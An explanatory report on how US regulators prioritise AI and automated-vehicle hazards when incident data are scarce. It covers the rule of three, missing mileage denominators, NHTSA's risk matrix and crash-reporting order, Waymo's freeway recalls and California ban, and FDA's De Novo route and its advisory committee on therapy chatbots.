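# How regulators rank AI hazards when there is little incident data

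## How a hazard can be ranked without incident data

Government agencies that oversee products don't have enough staff to address every hazard, so they rank them. For a product that has been in use for decades, they can start with how many people it injured last year, how badly, and how often relative to its use. AI companies have put their systems into hiring offices, hospitals and cars within a few years, and for most of those uses nobody has these figures. Agencies that want to write rules for AI still have to choose what to work on first. Agencies for roads, medical devices, chemicals and software security faced the same lack of data earlier and developed their own methods, which share a few ideas about what a regulator can infer when there are no recorded incidents.

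### Terms

A *hazard* is something that could cause harm, whether or not it has done so. A chatbot that can explain how to make a dangerous chemical is a hazard even if no user has ever asked it to. *Risk* combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. The chatbot's risk depends on how many people would act on the answer, how many of them would succeed, and how many others they would injure.

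An *incident* is an event in which a system caused or contributed to harm. In 2023, a human driver in San Francisco struck a woman and threw her in front of a driverless car from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car then pulled over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. A *near miss* is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) includes a passenger's account of a near miss in a car from Waymo, the largest US robotaxi operator. The car reached the edge of its Miami service area and stopped diagonally across a highway on-ramp for 45 minutes. Several drivers swerved around it, and nobody crashed.

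A *standard* is a written requirement or test, binding or voluntary, that a product is supposed to meet. For example, a standard could use the same test for every company to check whether its driverless cars recognise a closed lane. *Triage* is deciding which hazards get scarce staff time and rules first. A small AI office might have to work on either that lane test or an audit rule for hiring software this year, and leave the other for next year.

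Published definitions of "hazard" vary. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), a paper for the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, defines an AI hazard as an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident, which includes near misses. Separating near misses from other hazards helps with ranking, because an agency can count near misses, while other hazards may not have produced any events to count.

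### What to investigate, and what to write a standard for

In triage, an agency decides whether to investigate and whether to write a standard, two decisions that people often confuse. When it investigates, the agency finds out what went wrong with a particular product or in a particular event and decides whether the maker must fix it. It needs only a suspicion to begin, and it can easily drop the matter. A standard applies to every maker, including those whose products have caused no problems. Before writing one, an agency needs reason to think that the hazard affects the whole type of product, and a test that separates good versions from bad.

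According to the AI Incident Database's *Waymo Driver* page, 13 of Waymo's robotaxis reportedly entered closed or active freeway construction zones in Arizona and California in April and May 2026. Waymo reportedly restricted its freeway operations and later recalled 3,871 driving systems, according to the same database. The recall repairs only Waymo's cars. Regulators would need a common test to find out whether a competitor's car would drive into the same construction zone.

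Hazards that rank high for investigation can rank low for standard-setting. A new failure that nobody understands should be among the first to be investigated, but it is hard to write a good standard for something so poorly understood.

### Why the data are missing

An empty incident file has three common causes, and each calls for a different response.

If a harm is rare, more use will eventually reveal its rate, possibly after people have died. In the meantime, the agency can watch for milder, more frequent events with the same cause. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws lessons for the United States from nine safety-critical industries, discusses near-miss reporting partly for this reason. However, the milder events may not share a cause with the severe ones. Parking scrapes, for example, are common but may have little to do with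 fatal high-speed crashes.

If the technology is new, few people have used it, so few harms could have happened yet. Evidence will build up quickly if somebody records how much it is used from the start. Until then, the agency has to rely on evidence from the most similar older product and judge how similar the two are. Any rule written at this stage should include a review date.

A lack of incident data may also mean that harm is happening but nobody is recording it. Employers need not disclose when software screens a job application, so a rejected applicant may never learn that an algorithm was involved. Waiting doesn't help in such cases, because ten years without reports are no more informative than one. The agency has to create a record by requiring reports or doing its own audit. Police have logged road crashes for generations, yet about half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes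 in the US go unreported, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

An agency often cannot tell from its records alone why they contain few incidents. Treating an unrecorded harm as a rare one is a serious mistake.

### The rule of three

For a rare harm and a known amount of use, there is a simple calculation. Suppose that each trial (a mile, a patient, a conversation) carries the same small chance *p* of harm, and that the trials are independent. The chance of getting through *n* trials with no harm at all is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Now find the value of *p* at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

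(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very nearly −*p*, which leaves

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

With 95% confidence, a record with no harms rules out only those rates at which we would expect three or more harms in a run of that length. If the true rate were above this bound, the run would have produced at least one harm more than 95% of the time.

The rule comes from medicine. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it for more than 30 patients, as a reminder to surgeons who reported series of operations with no deaths. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, describe an old contrast agent for X-rays that causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. Doctors give a new agent to 167 patients and see no reaction.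 The upper bound is 3/167, or 1.8%, twelve times the old agent's known rate. Doctors would have to give the new agent to about 2,000 patients without a serious reaction to show that it is no worse than the old one.

Winkler and colleagues also warn against using the bound as an estimate. An agency that ranked hazards by their upper bounds would put the least-tested products at the top, harmless or not, while ranking by the harm observed so far would score them all zero and put them at the bottom. Winkler and colleagues instead propose a Bayesian method, in which the analyst states a belief before seeing the data and then updates it. Someone who starts from the old agent's rate of 0.15%, and is 95% sure that the new agent's rate is below 0.75%, ends up with a best estimate of 0.022% after seeing no events in the 167 patients. A different starting belief gives a different answer, because with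 no events in the data, much of the result comes from judgement. It is better to have that judgement written down.

A cautious estimate can also understate a risk. One author's newborn daughter tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder, the first positive in about 13,000 screenings. Using the rule of three's cautiously high figure for the false-alarm rate gave a 1.8% chance that she had the disorder, while using the paper's best estimate of that rate gave 5.3%.

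### Deaths per mile

Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to safety* (2016) applied this reasoning to self-driving cars and became the standard statement of the problem. Winner's *How to Address the Approval Trap for Autonomous Vehicles* (2015) had already compared test kilometres with expected crashes in the same statistical way. In 2013, Americans died on the roads at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance a fleet would have to drive without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that it is no deadlier than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

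That is the most favourable case, because it assumes a perfect run. To estimate a death rate to within 20%, a tester needs about (1.96/0.2)², or 96, deaths to count, and at the human rate 96 deaths take 8.8 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock made the same calculations for injuries and crashes:

| Miles needed to show… | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
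|---|---|---|---|
| a rate no higher than the human one, with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| a rate 20% better than the human one (80% chance of detecting it) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Driverless cars have since driven more miles than the table's injury and crash columns require. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had logged 271.3 million miles with no human driver, and counted 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. An independent IIHS comparison, on about 50 million miles up to 2024, found 81% fewer. A difference that large takes far fewer miles to detect than the 20% improvement in the table.

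Over 271 million miles, drivers at the national average would have had about three fatalities, so even a record with no deaths would only just have reached the 95% mark. The record now includes deaths. NBC Bay Area reported the first fatal crash involving a driverless car in January 2025. That September, a motorcyclist hit the back of a turning Waymo, was thrown into the path of another car, and died in hospital. Deaths count regardless of fault, because the human benchmark also counts every death. One death raises the 3 in 3/*n* to about 4.7 and the required distance to roughly 435 million miles, and two raise them to about 6.3 and 580 million. Waymo says that it has too few miles to test for a difference in deaths, and it does not report them as a separate category.

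The benchmark also changes. *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026), from the US road-safety agency NHTSA, puts the 2025 rate at 1.10, down from 1.19 the year before. The calculation also assumes that the system under test stays the same and is used in the same way. Strigini (2025) states this condition in the mailing-list thread *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, while accepting Kalra and Paddock's conclusion. According to another post in the thread, every software update may invalidate earlier experience. Waymo pools miles across its releases, as researchers commonly do with car safety features, because splitting them would leave too few miles in each group.

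The same problem arises for chatbots. If a chatbot gives no dangerous answers to a thousand test questions, the upper bound on its rate of dangerous answers is still 0.3%, which would allow three million across a billion real questions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) partly address this by estimating how likely each test question is to draw out the bad behaviour. They then use the pattern among the highest estimates to forecast failures across up to a thousand times as many queries.

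### The missing denominator

All of this arithmetic needs *n*, the amount of use, which is the *denominator* in a rate of harm. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, calls the lack of a denominator the most important unsolved measurement challenge in the field. If reports of AI harm double in a year, the count alone doesn't show whether systems are failing more often, people are reporting more, detection has improved, or use has doubled.

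Self-driving cars are a partial exception. IIHS notes that no national rule in the United States requires companies to report the miles they drive. Waymo volunteers its mileage, but its competitors release little or nothing, so IIHS had crash reports for several companies but could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo. In China, the robotaxi service Apollo Go has announced more than 118 million driverless miles, but the government publishes no crash data to compare with that mileage.

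Elsewhere it is often unclear what to count. For deepfakes the unit could be files made, people who saw them, or occasions on which one could do damage, and nobody keeps a register of any of these. In hiring, an estimated 99% of Fortune 500 companies use applicant tracking systems, but the number of individual decisions that AI shapes is unknown. Hospitals keep better records, but Santoro finds three possible units there: every output the software generates, every decision in which a clinician responds to one, and every patient encounter in which the software is running. Suppose ten patients come to harm over 500 hospital stays, with 2,000 AI-assisted decisions and 100,000 outputs. The rate is 2% per stay, 0.5% per decision or 0.01% per output, so a company defending its product and a lawyer suing it would choose different units.

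Even a rate with a good denominator doesn't establish cause. Patients are also harmed in hospitals without AI, so only a comparison with unassisted care would show how much harm the software added.

### Two errors and a default rule

A regulator can err by regulating something harmless or by missing something harmful. Let *q* be the probability that a hazard is real, *L* the loss from leaving a real hazard unregulated, and *C* the loss from a needless rule. Regulating makes sense when *q* × *L* is greater than (1 − *q*) × *C*, or when *q* is greater than *C*/(*C* + *L*). If *L* is 99 times *C*, regulating makes sense when the hazard has more than a 1% chance of being real.

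With incident data, an agency can estimate *q*. Without them, its staff can defend almost any value, but the agency must still decide whether to act. A *default rule* fixes in advance what it must do with a hazard when the data are missing. For example, if a driverless fleet has driven 50 million miles with no deaths, the upper bound on its death rate is 6 per 100 million miles, more than five times the human rate, but the true rate could be close to zero. A rule that presumes danger until the company proves safety keeps the fleet off the road, while one that presumes safety until the agency proves danger lets it keep driving, because the agency has no deaths to cite as evidence.

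Kalra and Paddock's statistical test assumes by default that the cars are no safer than human drivers unless the data show otherwise. This guards against approving a dangerous car, but a fleet that really was 20% safer would fail the test half the time even after 5 billion miles. They regard wrongly holding back a safer car as perhaps the less worrying error, but still a serious one, because people keep dying in ordinary crashes in the meantime. Waymo gives this error more weight and cites RAND modelling in which early release of cars only slightly safer than humans prevents more harm than waiting for much better ones. Waymo has an obvious interest in that conclusion, and the argument depends on the cars already being slightly safer, which is uncertain when data are missing.

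The default presumption also affects whether the data are ever collected. A company that must prove its product is safe before selling it has a reason to count the miles driven or patients treated. If regulators presume the product is safe, the company has much less reason to keep count. In a field like hiring, where nobody has to count the decisions, the evidence that could overturn the presumption may never exist.

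## Road vehicles: how NHTSA ranks defects and self-driving crashes

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety agency, has decades of crash records, but it also has to deal with faults that have hurt few people or none. Its Office of Defects Investigation looks for faults and presses carmakers to recall the vehicles, and it can start from a handful of failures that injured nobody. Other NHTSA staff write safety standards, starting mainly from deaths and injuries, so a new hazard has a better chance of getting attention from the defects office.

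### From a complaint to a recall

Suppose a car's steering briefly locks in a car park. The driver, or anyone else who knows about it, can report this to NHTSA online or by phone. According to NHTSA's *Risk-Based Processes for Safety Defect Analysis and Management of Recalls* (2020), the division responsible for that manufacturer reads new complaints every day. Staff drop any that don't concern a vehicle safety defect, such as complaints about seat upholstery, bicycles or the road surface, and combine the rest with other reports of the same fault.

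Carmakers supply much of the other evidence. Every quarter they send NHTSA their production figures and totals for warranty claims, property damage and customer complaints, along with details of any death or injury blamed on a defect. NHTSA's statisticians search these figures for outliers.

In 2019, NHTSA received 75,267 complaints and found that 32,482 of them (43%) needed further review. It counted 88 formal investigations that year, but these seem to include cases from earlier years, because the same document lists only 37 new ones. Manufacturers carried out 966 recalls that year, covering 38.6 million vehicles. NHTSA says recalls outnumber investigations because manufacturers often agree to a recall after discussing the evidence with its staff, which makes an investigation unnecessary. The staff's ranking of a fault therefore matters before any investigation opens, because they use it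 to decide what to raise with manufacturers.

The Transportation Department's Inspector General describes the ranking procedure in *NHTSA Has Not Fully Established and Applied Its Risk-Based Process* (2023). An investigator gives each potential defect a colour from a risk matrix and a second score that ranks it against the other defects under review. If the colour is red or the defect is of "high interest", the investigator refers it to the division head. The office's leaders then decide at a weekly "Hot Issues" meeting whether to open a preliminary evaluation, in which they demand technical information from the manufacturer and which they aim to finish in 120 days. If they need tests or more analysis, they move on to an engineering analysis, which they aim to finish in a year. NHTSA can order a recall at the end, but manufacturers usually start one first.

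### The risk matrix

A risk matrix is a table with severity on one side and frequency on the other. NHTSA's severity levels combine how badly a failure could injure someone with whether the driver would get any warning, such as a dashboard light or an odd noise. Severe injuries are those at level 3 or above on the Abbreviated Injury Scale, a standard medical scale, and include deaths. The frequency levels are based on how often the failure has occurred in a given period, adjusted for exposure. This is NHTSA's generic version:

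| Severity level | Possible injury | Warning to the driver | Frequency 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Severe or fatal | None or poor | Yellow | Red | Red | Red | Red |
| 4 | Moderate | None or poor | Green | Yellow | Red | Red | Red |
| 3 | Severe or fatal | Reasonable or good | Green | Green | Yellow | Red | Red |
| 2 | Moderate | Reasonable or good | Green | Green | Green | Yellow | Red |
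| 1 | Minor | Not considered | Green | Green | Green | Green | Yellow |

If steering can lock without warning at motorway speed, the fault belongs at severity level 5, which is yellow at frequency level 1 and red from frequency level 2 upwards. If the steering instead grows heavy and a warning light comes on for several days before it locks, the possible injury is the same, but most drivers would have time to get to a garage. The fault therefore drops to severity level 3, which is green at frequency levels 1 and 2, yellow at level 3 and red from level 4.

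A cell in the table is green if its severity and frequency levels add up to 5 or less, yellow if they add up to 6, and red if they add up to more. A good warning lowers the total by two, while a moderate injury instead of a severe one lowers it by only one. So a fault that could moderately injure people without warning ranks above an equally frequent one that could kill them after a warning. That is defensible if drivers respond to warnings, but many people ignore dashboard lights.

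Severity in this matrix means the harm a failure could cause, and the frequency appears to include failures that did no harm. The steering that locked in the car park counts towards the total even though nobody got hurt. A fault can therefore be rated red before it injures anyone. But the first frequency column has no red cell, so a hazard that has never occurred can't be rated above yellow, however many people it might kill.

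The matrix also assumes that a car has a driver. In a robotaxi, a passenger may notice that something is wrong but usually can't steer or brake, so most faults in the driving system seem to belong in the rows for faults without warning, at severity level 4 or 5.

### Objections to risk matrices

The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox set out the standard criticisms in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). Typical matrices are so coarse that they can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of hazard pairs, in some cases less than a tenth. They can rank a smaller risk above a larger one. When frequent hazards tend to be mild and severe ones rare, a matrix can do worse than ranking at random. Cox also argued that agencies shouldn't use the colours to allocate money, because the colours don't reflect what it would cost to reduce each risk.

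NHTSA's matrix is open to the same criticisms. NHTSA sets the frequency cut-offs separately for each kind of hazard, so this example assumes that level 1 means up to one failure per 100,000 vehicles and level 2 means one to ten. Faults A and B both occur without warning. Fault A occurs 0.9 times per 100,000 vehicles and always kills someone, while fault B occurs 1.1 times and breaks someone's thigh bone. Both count as "severe or fatal", but B falls in the higher frequency level, so A is yellow and B is red, although A does far more harm. Fault C has the same effect as B and is also red, although it occurs 9.9 times per 100,000 vehicles, nine times as often.

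NHTSA calls its matrices "deliberative tools" and says it keeps refining them. Engineers who discuss A and B at a meeting would presumably see that A is worse, so the wrong colours need not lead to a wrong decision. But investigators refer red and high-interest issues to the meeting, so a fault with the wrong colour may never be discussed there.

The ranking also depends on staff recording and discussing the scores, and the Inspector General found that they often didn't. Of 182 potential defects under review in September 2021, 74 had no priority score, including some involving fires, fuel leaks and car seats separating from their bases. Auditors then looked at the two highest-scoring issues in each of the five divisions. More than eight months later, the office was still reviewing five of these ten and had not opened an investigation into them, although three were red. NHTSA's procedure does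 not require it to investigate red issues.

In a sample of 27 investigations from 2018 and 2019, 26 took longer than their targets. Preliminary evaluations had been open for 617 days on average, five times the target, and engineering analyses for 1,001 days. Eleven of the 27 were still open when the auditors counted, so the final averages will be higher. Preliminary evaluations in the 2021 sample averaged 296 days, but those cases were newer and half the sample was still open, so this doesn't show that the office had become faster. Staff blamed a surge in correspondence, slow replies from manufacturers, and the time needed to write tactful refusals of public petitions. The targets dated from 2011, and the Inspector General asked NHTSA to check whether they were realistic.

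The "high interest" route is an exception to the scoring. Officials told the auditors that an issue might qualify because the media had covered it or because it involved driver-assistance technology. This lets the office look at a new technology before it has many failures to count. But NHTSA had no written definition of high interest, so which issues qualified depended on what its staff and journalists happened to notice.

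### Choosing which standards to write

A federal vehicle safety standard sets a minimum level of performance. GAO's *Vehicle Safety* (2016), a report by Congress's audit agency, gives the accelerator rule as an example. The throttle must return to idle when the driver releases the pedal, but manufacturers choose how to achieve this, so they could move from mechanical to electronic systems under the same rule.

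NHTSA's *Vehicle Safety Rulemaking and Research Priority Plan 2009-2011* (2009) gives four grounds for prioritizing a project. One is a large safety benefit, which depends on how many people the problem affects, how well a fix would work, and whether the fix is available and practicable. A project can also qualify because it protects vulnerable people, such as children, older people or people with impaired vision, or because it concerns vehicles that carry many passengers. The fourth ground covers other considerations, such as energy security. NHTSA used the same four categories in its plan for 2015 to 2017 and named crash data and the technology available to address the problems as the two main influences on its choices.

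The size of a safety benefit is roughly the number of people harmed multiplied by the share of that harm a fix would prevent. Drunk-driving crashes killed 10,076 people in the US in 2013, so a device that prevented half of those deaths would save about 5,000 lives a year. NHTSA gave priority to research on a sensor that would detect alcohol in drivers, although in 2015 the project was still building a prototype for a research vehicle. By contrast, if driverless cars have entered closed freeway lanes without hurting anyone, even a perfect fix would have no measurable benefit.

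This makes new technology more likely to be prioritised as a solution than as a hazard. The 2015 plan included a proposal to require new cars to exchange their speed and position by radio, because NHTSA could estimate how many existing crashes the resulting warnings might prevent. The plan included vehicle automation as a research programme, with a framework for estimating benefits due in 2015 and a roadmap due in 2016.

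Even with good records, the ranking depends on whether the agency counts crashes or deaths. In the 2009 plan, rear-end collisions were the most common type of crash, at 28% of the total, but accounted for only 5% of road deaths. Cars running off the road made up 23% of crashes but 41% of deaths, the largest share.

A new hazard can still get priority in other ways. The 2009 plan let NHTSA rely on its own judgement of potential safety effects when it needed more research to identify a fix and its benefits. The category for vulnerable people doesn't depend on a count either. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo reported that its cars sometimes stopped for a school bus and then drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop sign was still out. An agency could give this hazard priority because it endangers children, without waiting to see how many got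 hurt.

### Crash reports from automated cars

Since 2021, NHTSA has collected some data on automated driving through its Standing General Order. The order applies only to the companies it names, which numbered 106 in May 2026. It covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving under certain conditions, as in a robotaxi, and Level 2 driver-assistance systems, which steer and control speed but need a human driver to pay attention throughout. A crash counts if the system was on at any point during the crash or the 30 seconds before it.

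NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) sets out the current rules. For both kinds of system, a company has five days to report a crash after learning that it killed someone, sent someone to hospital, set off an airbag, or struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For automated driving systems, this also applies to crashes after which a vehicle needed towing. Companies must report less serious crashes of automated systems by the 15th of the following month if there was any property damage and one of three things is true: the damage probably exceeds $1,000, no other vehicle took part, or the automated car hit something rather than being hit. NHTSA expects 9,574 responses a year:

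| System | Five-day reports | Monthly reports | Updates to earlier reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2 driver assistance | 3,704 | Not required | 333 |
| Automated driving | 2,810 | 2,615 | 112 |

A company must report when it hears of a crash, even if it has not checked what happened, so NHTSA gets the information while the evidence is fresh. A robotaxi operator gets data directly from its cars, but a manufacturer that sells cars with Level 2 systems may not learn of a crash unless the owner complains. NHTSA warns in its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* that a company may report more crashes simply because it has better data.

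Consumer Reports (2026), a non-profit that tests products, noted in its comment on the order that Ford learned of a fatal crash in San Antonio involving its driver-assistance system from a social media post two weeks later. Ford learned of another in Philadelphia a month after it happened, when federal investigators got in touch. Ford was collecting data from its cars but had not designed that system to send crash reports. Consumer Reports supported renewing the order but wanted companies that can monitor their cars to be required to find and report crashes. It also objected to companies withholding their written accounts of crashes as confidential business information.

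### Near misses and mileage

In May 2026, NHTSA asked the White House budget office to approve the reporting requirements for another three years. NHTSA had received 14 public comments on the requirements, four of them from one person. In its reply to the comments, the agency declined to add near misses or fleet mileage to them.

NHTSA objects to collecting near misses because it would increase the burden on companies. It had just cut the estimated annual burden from 31,319 hours to 19,208 and wanted to focus on the kinds of report that had most often led to investigations. It also prefers a definition of a crash that leaves little to a company's judgement. Under the order, a crash requires physical contact, whereas companies would have to decide for themselves what counts as a near miss. Cautious companies might then report many more near misses than careless ones.

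The case for collecting near-miss reports is that the defects office already uses such events when drivers complain about ordinary cars. Robotaxi companies own their fleets, so there are no private owners to complain. Reports from passengers, police and journalists can fill part of the gap, and NHTSA says it uses complaints and media reports as well as the order. Manufacturers must also tell NHTSA about any safety defect within five working days of when they knew, or should have known, about it. But a company makes that report only after concluding that it has a defect, whereas near-miss reports would let NHTSA's own staff look for the pattern. The public may be in favour too. In a Consumer Reports survey of 2,228 adults in January 2026, 89% said that companies should have to report collisions "or other incidents that jeopardize safety".

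NHTSA says that the order is an early-warning system that was not designed for comparing companies, and that the agency can ask for mileage in a follow-up investigation. However, investigators decide whether to open an investigation using NHTSA's own matrix, which needs a frequency adjusted for exposure. For ordinary cars, the quarterly production figures provide a rough denominator, but the order requires no equivalent figure.

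Reporting mileage would probably take driverless fleets little time. If the 67 companies that NHTSA expects to report automated-driving crashes each spent two hours a month on it, they would add about 1,600 hours a year, or 8%, to the total reporting time. Reporting mileage would be harder for Level 2 systems, since some manufacturers can't tell when a driver has the system switched on. NHTSA could have required mileage from the driverless fleets alone.

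The same notice mentions plans to turn the order into a regulation, but NHTSA had not published a proposal as of May 2026. A regulation would be harder to weaken or withdraw because the agency would have to propose any change and take public comments first.

### Waymo on the freeway

Under the order, Waymo did not have to report that its cars had entered closed freeway lanes unless they hit something. NHTSA learned of the problem through other channels, including Waymo's recall filings. In its June 2026 recall over construction zones, Waymo described the risk as an increased chance of collision from driving at speed in one (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026). Waymo made an earlier filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), after one of its unoccupied cars came to an impassable flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit on 20 April.

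Early recalls are easier for Waymo than for most carmakers because it owns its cars and can update their software itself. Other carmakers usually have to write to every owner and rely on them to bring the car in. A fix this easy is worth making even if the hazard is unlikely to be real.

The June recall did not solve the problem. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the DMV cited "recurrent incursions" that earlier corrections had not stopped. Waymo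 then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the ban did not apply.

The DMV doesn't use NHTSA's matrix, but the matrix would probably lead to a similar conclusion. A driverless car travelling at speed through a closed lane could kill a road worker, and there is no driver to warn, so the hazard belongs at severity level 5. That level is yellow at the lowest frequency and red at any higher one, so repeated events matter a great deal. Without the cut-offs for this kind of hazard or the number of freeway miles, nobody can say which frequency column it belongs in.

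Waymo said that the Route 101 incident involved no injuries or collisions and called the episodes "largely isolated". It also cites 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. That figure is a poor measure of the risk in closed lanes because it is an average over all Waymo's driving, and incursions are too rare to change it much, even if one eventually killed someone. If the average holds on freeways, the ban also adds risk, because some passengers will now travel with human drivers, who crash more often.

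About a week after the DMV's order, Waymo filed two more recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for junctions where police direct traffic by hand. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, puts the number of vehicles at 4,488. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* (2026) cites a report of 3,871, which matches the June recall and may have been carried over from it. Waymo had reportedly sent out an update for the police signals but was still working on a fix for the closed lanes. The DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards before it lets them back on freeways. In the meantime, Waymo is testing on freeways with trained specialists at the wheel.

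## Medical devices: how the FDA treats a product with no precedent

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does much of its ranking of medical devices before they go on sale. The maker of a new kind of device usually has to go to the FDA before selling it, whereas a carmaker can launch a new driving system without NHTSA's approval, and that agency steps in when faults appear. If nothing like the device is legally on the market, the law puts it in the highest-risk class until the maker shows that it belongs in a lower one.

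### The three classes

FDA sorts devices by how much control it needs over them to be reasonably sure that they are safe and effective.

| Class | Example | What the maker must do |
|---|---|---|
| I | Tongue depressor | Follow the general controls that apply to all devices, such as registering with FDA and reporting serious problems. Most class I devices need no review before sale. |
| II | Powered wheelchair | Follow the general controls and the "special controls" for that type of device, such as a performance test or a clinical trial. Most need a 510(k) review. |
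| III | Heart pacemaker | Follow the general controls and win premarket approval by proving, usually with clinical trials, that this particular product is safe and effective. |

In a 510(k) submission, the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to a *predicate*, a device already legally on the market. Both must have the same intended use, and any difference in technology must not raise new kinds of safety question. Nearly all AI devices take this route. *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026), a count by Innolitics, a consultancy that works on FDA submissions, lists 86 authorisations in that quarter, 84 of them through 510(k)s.

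### De Novo and the first applicant

A device with no predicate falls into class III automatically, even if it looks harmless. Its maker can seek premarket approval or file a De Novo request, arguing that class I or II controls would be enough. If FDA agrees, it puts the device in the lower class and writes a regulation for that type of device, including any special controls. Later makers can then use the first device as a predicate and file a 510(k), as long as they meet the same controls.

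Stanza, a smartphone program for the chronic pain condition fibromyalgia, went through this process. It guides patients through a form of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which teaches people to change unhelpful patterns of thought and behaviour. FDA granted the request in May 2023, after 169 days. Innolitics' *De Novo Classification Request for Stanza*, a copy of FDA's record, shows that the resulting category covers any prescription program that delivers behavioural therapy for fibromyalgia symptoms by computer. A competitor with a similar program can now use Stanza as a predicate and has a list of controls to meet.

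Under this default rule, FDA doesn't have to estimate how often a new device will hurt people, because the company must produce the evidence before selling the device. But the order in which FDA writes special controls depends on who applies. The two De Novo decisions in the second quarter of 2026 created categories for neurological classification and for assessing burn wounds, and one in August 2025 created a category for software that predicts the course of prostate cancer from pathology images (Imaging Technology News, *AI-Digital Pathology Software for Prostate Cancer Care Receives FDA De Novo*, 2025). FDA created the burn category because a company had a product ready, so it didn't need to judge whether burns were more urgent than, say, software that misses sepsis. If no company files for a type of device, that type gets no special controls, however much harm it might do.

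The first applicant also influences the standard, because FDA writes the controls while reviewing that product and its trial results. One advantage is that at least one product has already met the standard. But going first is expensive, and competitors benefit from the work. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer who advises device companies, told MedTech Dive, a trade news site, that "no one really wants to be the guinea pig" and that many companies are keeping generative AI to uses that FDA doesn't regulate until the agency clarifies what it wants.

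### The November 2025 committee

On 6 November 2025, the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, about generative AI devices for mental health. The FDA had never authorised one, so it gave the committee a hypothetical product to discuss. The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) describes a chatbot that holds conversations like a human therapist's and is built on a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. A doctor prescribes it to an adult with major depressive disorder who has repeatedly refused therapy but is willing to try software, and the patient uses it alone at home.

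Committee members expected the chatbot to give more people earlier access to therapy, especially in rural areas, and to help spot patients who need more care. FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) also lists the risks they raised. The chatbot could miss signs that a patient is in danger or give unsafe or invented advice. Its behaviour could drift as the developer updates the model. It could treat some groups worse than others, leak private conversations, or encourage patients to depend on it.

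The committee wanted evidence on these risks before sale. Members didn't favour comparing the chatbot with a waiting list, because almost any regular attention might look effective compared with no treatment. They wanted trials to measure patients' daily functioning as well as their scores on the PHQ-9, a standard depression questionnaire. They also wanted few exclusion criteria, since a trial that leaves out suicidal patients can't show how the chatbot responds to them.

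According to the committee, developers should also measure how often the chatbot misses a crisis, which takes more data than a typical depression score does. If the chatbot flags all 60 crisis messages in a trial, its true miss rate could still be as high as 5% by the rule of three. The committee's suggestion of working in stages would help, because supervising clinicians could catch misses while the developer counted them. *FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee Considers Generative AI Therapy Chatbots for Depression* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, describes a process in which developers would begin with clinicians supervising and move to semi-autonomous use only as the evidence allowed.

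Members wanted developers to track symptoms, overuse and changes in performance once the product was on sale, and to keep the chatbot from drifting beyond its approved use. Patients and clinicians would need a clear way to report harm. The label would have to state that the therapist is not human, and the app could include a single button for reaching emergency help.

FDA then asked about versions with less supervision. The committee ranked them as follows:

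| Version | Committee's view of the risk | What it would want |
|---|---|---|
| Prescription, for adults with diagnosed depression | The starting point | Controlled trials, an escalation plan and monitoring |
| Over the counter, for adults with diagnosed depression | Significantly higher | Mild cases only, with evidence as strong as for supervised use |
| Over the counter, diagnosing and treating depression itself | Substantially higher again | Close agreement with clinicians' diagnoses, and extensive randomised trials |
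| Over the counter, diagnosing and treating several conditions | Highest | A very high bar, including long-term research |

Members also thought a version for children or adolescents would carry substantially more risk than the adult one. They had no incident rate for any of these products, since none existed. Their ranking follows how much work the chatbot takes over from a clinician and how much harm a mistake could do before anyone noticed. This is a reasonable way to rank hazards without data, but it gives only an order, so it can't show whether the over-the-counter version is twice or fifty times as dangerous.

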